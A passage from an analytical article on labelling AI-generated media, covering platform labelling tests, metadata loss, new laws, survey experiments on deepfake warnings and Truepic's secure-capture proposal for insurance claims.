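| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Labelling has probably improved, but Instagram's jump is only a rough measure because the two tests used different tools and the second was small. Some labels are also hard to see. In a separate collection of 10,722 public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description.

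IPTC traced many of the March failures to mismatched formats. Instagram seemed to look for a plain metadata field that Meta's generator fills in, and to ignore C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but not the version of C2PA that Google used. By March, Ibrahim's prediction had therefore come true on LinkedIn, which labelled everything from OpenAI, but not yet on Instagram. Engineers can fix problems like these, which supports McGregor's view that slow adoption was a bigger obstacle than missing technology.

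Ordinary handling also destroys the record. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original markings were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find those companies' markings. The tools look for hidden watermarks, so the watermarks had probably survived even though the signed records had not. This makes Truepic's 2023 scepticism about watermarks look too strong, at least for files that nobody has deliberately attacked.

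The upload tests also overstate how well the system works, because the researchers left the markings in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore examined 500 public posts by hand to see what happens to fakes in circulation. Among the 400 they had found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. Forty-three is a small number, and the annotators may have missed the most convincing fakes. But Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) also found that the overwhelming majority of the AI-generated misinformation it identified on TikTok and YouTube had no label. It estimated that AI had generated 24% of the misinformation it identified on TikTok and 19% on YouTube.

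Platforms are starting to look for AI content without relying on the maker's markings. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported in November that X was testing automatic tags for posts that AI may have generated. Detection could catch some fakes that signing misses, but it will also label some real videos. YouTube lets creators remove a label based only on its internal detector, which protects honest creators from mistakes but also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

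The legislative pressure McGregor expected has partly arrived. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It requires AI developers to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form, and people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose them visibly unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. The EU's Digital Services Act suggests that the largest platforms use prominent labels but does not strictly require it. California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August for large AI developers. From 1 January 2027, an amendment signed in October 2025, AB 853, will require large platforms to show users the provenance data in files. This requirement is the closest match to what McGregor wanted, but as of early December 2026 it had not taken effect.

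### What a missing label tells a viewer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the 1,000 videos on a website are synthetic. The makers sign half of the synthetic videos, and half of the signed ones keep their label after upload. That leaves 75 labelled videos and 925 unlabelled ones, and 225 of the 925 (24%) are synthetic. Viewers therefore learn very little from the lack of a label, which only lowers the chance that a video is synthetic from 30% to 24%.

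Even if platforms preserved every label, 150 of the 850 unlabelled videos (18%) would still be synthetic, because their makers never signed them. OpenAI applies the same caution in its own image checker, which gives no firm result when it finds no marking.

The 75 labels can still help the people who see them, if those people change what they believe or do.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

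*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main claim.

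The first experiment, in October 2023, compared an unlabelled post with posts labelled "AI-generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". The second, that December, tested labels that described how the image was made (AI had generated it, or someone had edited it), labels that warned it could mislead people, and labels that did both.

All the labels reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.21 would move a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 42nd percentile. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated". In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled produced the largest drop, 0.34.

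Sharing was harder to change. The "AI-generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. This matters for McGregor because a signed record most naturally supports this kind of label, while someone has to judge separately whether the image is misleading.

These experiments probably overstate the effect labels would have on a real feed. Participants looked at a single post, and some still said they had missed the label at first. The images were also all misleading, so lower belief was always an improvement. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt true ones as well as false ones. They also warn that labelling only some AI images may make the unlabelled ones look more authentic, though they did not test this.

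### A confession that viewers knew was fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) asked whether a fake still influences people after a clear warning. They made their own videos so nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, a fictional American official called John Carter appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", some read only that deepfakes exist, and others read no warning.

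The first experiment compared 75 people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning with 100 who saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the admission. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the warned group averaged 0.87 and the others −0.40. The later experiments added genuine recordings of the same scripts. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason:

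| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribe, real recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

The specific warning cut reliance on the fake bribe confession from 86% to 47%, but only 10% of those who couldn't hear the confession judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. Disbelieving the warning doesn't explain the gap, because in the third experiment, 30 of the 50 people who saw the deepfake with a warning agreed that it was fake, and half of those 30 still used it to conclude that the influencer was guilty.

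The row for the real bribe recording shows the opposite danger, since a false warning seems to have led some people to discount genuine evidence. A politician would hope for the same effect from a false "AI-generated" label. The effect was much smaller for the influencer, and the exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only 34 to 60 people.

The main weakness is that Carter is fictional, so participants had almost no information except the video, and some may have treated it as part of the story they were meant to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), gave participants more information. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read a briefing on an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician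 of being the driver. A warning reduced the accusation's influence, but the warned viewers still rated the politician as guiltier than people who had read only the briefing did. This case was also fictional, but the result makes it less likely that the first study's finding was a fluke.

Both teams showed their warnings on their own, immediately before the video. A small label that someone scrolls past will probably do less.

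On 6 August 2025, Chris Cuomo, a host on the American channel NewsNation, responded angrily to an Instagram clip in which a deepfake of the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez denounced a jeans advertisement in Congress (Salon, 2025). The clip had a visible watermark with the word "parody", and Pfefferkorn, in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, described it as "prominently labeled as AI-generated". The label reached Cuomo intact but didn't stop him from taking the clip as real. He deleted his post and apologised on air that night. Most viewers recognised the clip as fake, according to TV Insider's *NewsNation’s Chris Cuomo Roasted After Falling for AOC-Sydney Sweeney Deepfake*, but nobody knows how many of them the watermark helped.

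### "Visual risk" in an insurance claim

By late 2025 McGregor was making a different case, this time to businesses. In *Why you need to understand Visual Risk today*, he wrote that C2PA records and watermarks such as SynthID "are often stripped or lost as images move across the internet", and concluded that there is "no foolproof way to identify AI" online. He proposed secure capture, in which an app or device checks a photo and signs it the moment someone takes it.

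Images can enable fraud, for example when a driver makes an insurance claim for a dented car door. McGregor divides this visual risk into three layers: the pixels, the metadata and the device.

The pixel layer concerns whether the picture shows a real dent. The insurer refuses uploads and makes the driver take a new photo in a special camera app, which keeps out AI-generated dents and pictures from the web. But the driver could display a fake dent on a laptop and photograph the screen. The signature would still be valid, because the app did take that picture. McGregor suggests checking whether the scene has depth and looking for moiré patterns, the wavy bands that appear when a camera's grid of sensors photographs a screen's grid of pixels.

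The metadata layer covers when and where the driver took the photo. iPhone owners can edit both in the photo gallery, and other apps can feed a false location to the camera app during capture. McGregor gives the example of a fraudster who photographs jewellery in a shop with the phone's location falsely set to their home, insures the piece, and months later claims to have lost it.

The third layer is the phone. If its owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions or modified its firmware, the phone can pass false pictures and locations to an unaltered app. McGregor therefore recommends device attestation, in which a phone has to prove that nobody has tampered with it before the insurer accepts its pictures. In practice, this check has to come first because the other two depend on it. The app can then sign the photo and its data to the C2PA standard and send them over an encrypted connection.

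This is a sensible design, but McGregor oversells it when he calls secure capture the only way to "guarantee pixel authenticity". The defence against photographing a screen is a form of detection, and he gives no error rate for it. It is an easier problem than spotting AI content across the internet, though, because the insurer controls the app and could ask for a second angle or a short video taken while walking around the car.

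Even a perfect system would prove only that this phone photographed a real dent at this place and time. The driver might have made the dent with a hammer, or had it for years before buying the policy. An honest customer with an old or modified phone might also fail the device check and face a slower claim, so WITNESS's worry about exclusion applies to insurance too. Truepic says that labels on authentic content are applied at the creator's request, but a policyholder whose insurer demands the app has little choice.

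### A reversal or an extension?

McGregor already wanted signatures on authentic content in 2023, and Truepic had certified real photographs for years before that, so secure capture extends his earlier view. He has reversed himself on what labels for AI content can achieve, and his new position is much easier to defend. In 2023 he said they would let consumers stop guessing whether a video was a deepfake. Truepic's *Visual risk is growing*, a company post from around August 2025, calls AI labelling an important start but not enough, because people who want to deceive can always pick AI tools that don't mark their output. Axios had raised a similar objection when the Schick video came out.

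Adam Rose of Starling Lab, an academic research programme on data integrity, has reached a similar conclusion. "Instead of trying to label AI, we must label what's real," he wrote for Poynter (2026). He described people on social media dismissing as AI genuine footage of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had killed in Minneapolis days earlier. Rose also pointed out that few devices or platforms have fully adopted any provenance standard, and that email, messaging apps and news feeds may have no way to display provenance information.

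For the public, secure capture has the same problem as AI labels. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign photos as they take them, and AB 853 will require makers of new cameras to offer this option from 2028. But a platform that strips the record from a Sora video can also strip it from a genuine photograph. Secure capture also doesn't help the school principal in Ibrahim's 2023 example, who can't produce a signed recording of a speech that never took place.

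An insurer avoids most of these problems. The photo goes straight from the app to the company, so no platform can remove the record. A missing signature is also informative, because the insurer has told every claimant to use the app and can refuse unsigned photos. It also doesn't matter much whether people notice labels. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that anyone can paste a Content Credentials icon onto a picture, but an insurer's software can check the signature itself.

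Secure capture therefore works best for the customers Truepic most wants. In 2024, Ibrahim testified that Truepic's partners included the credit agencies Equifax and TransUnion and the insurers USAA and Jewelers Mutual. In a January announcement, Truepic (2026) called itself "the enterprise leader of Visual Risk Intelligence" and said that companies were increasingly using its technology against retail, recall and warranty fraud. McGregor's comment in the announcement was about helping retailers and manufacturers prevent visual fraud. Insurers were among Truepic's earliest customers, so this is partly a return to its original business.

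The size of the benefit is unclear. *Visual risk is growing* cites estimates of $308 billion a year lost to insurance fraud in the United States and $103 billion in fraudulent retail returns in 2024. Those totals cover every kind of fraud in each category, including inflated bills and staged accidents that a genuine photograph wouldn't expose. An insurer could test the benefit better by introducing secure capture for a random half of its claims and comparing the two halves on fraud found, amounts paid, and the number of honest customers who gave up on their claims.
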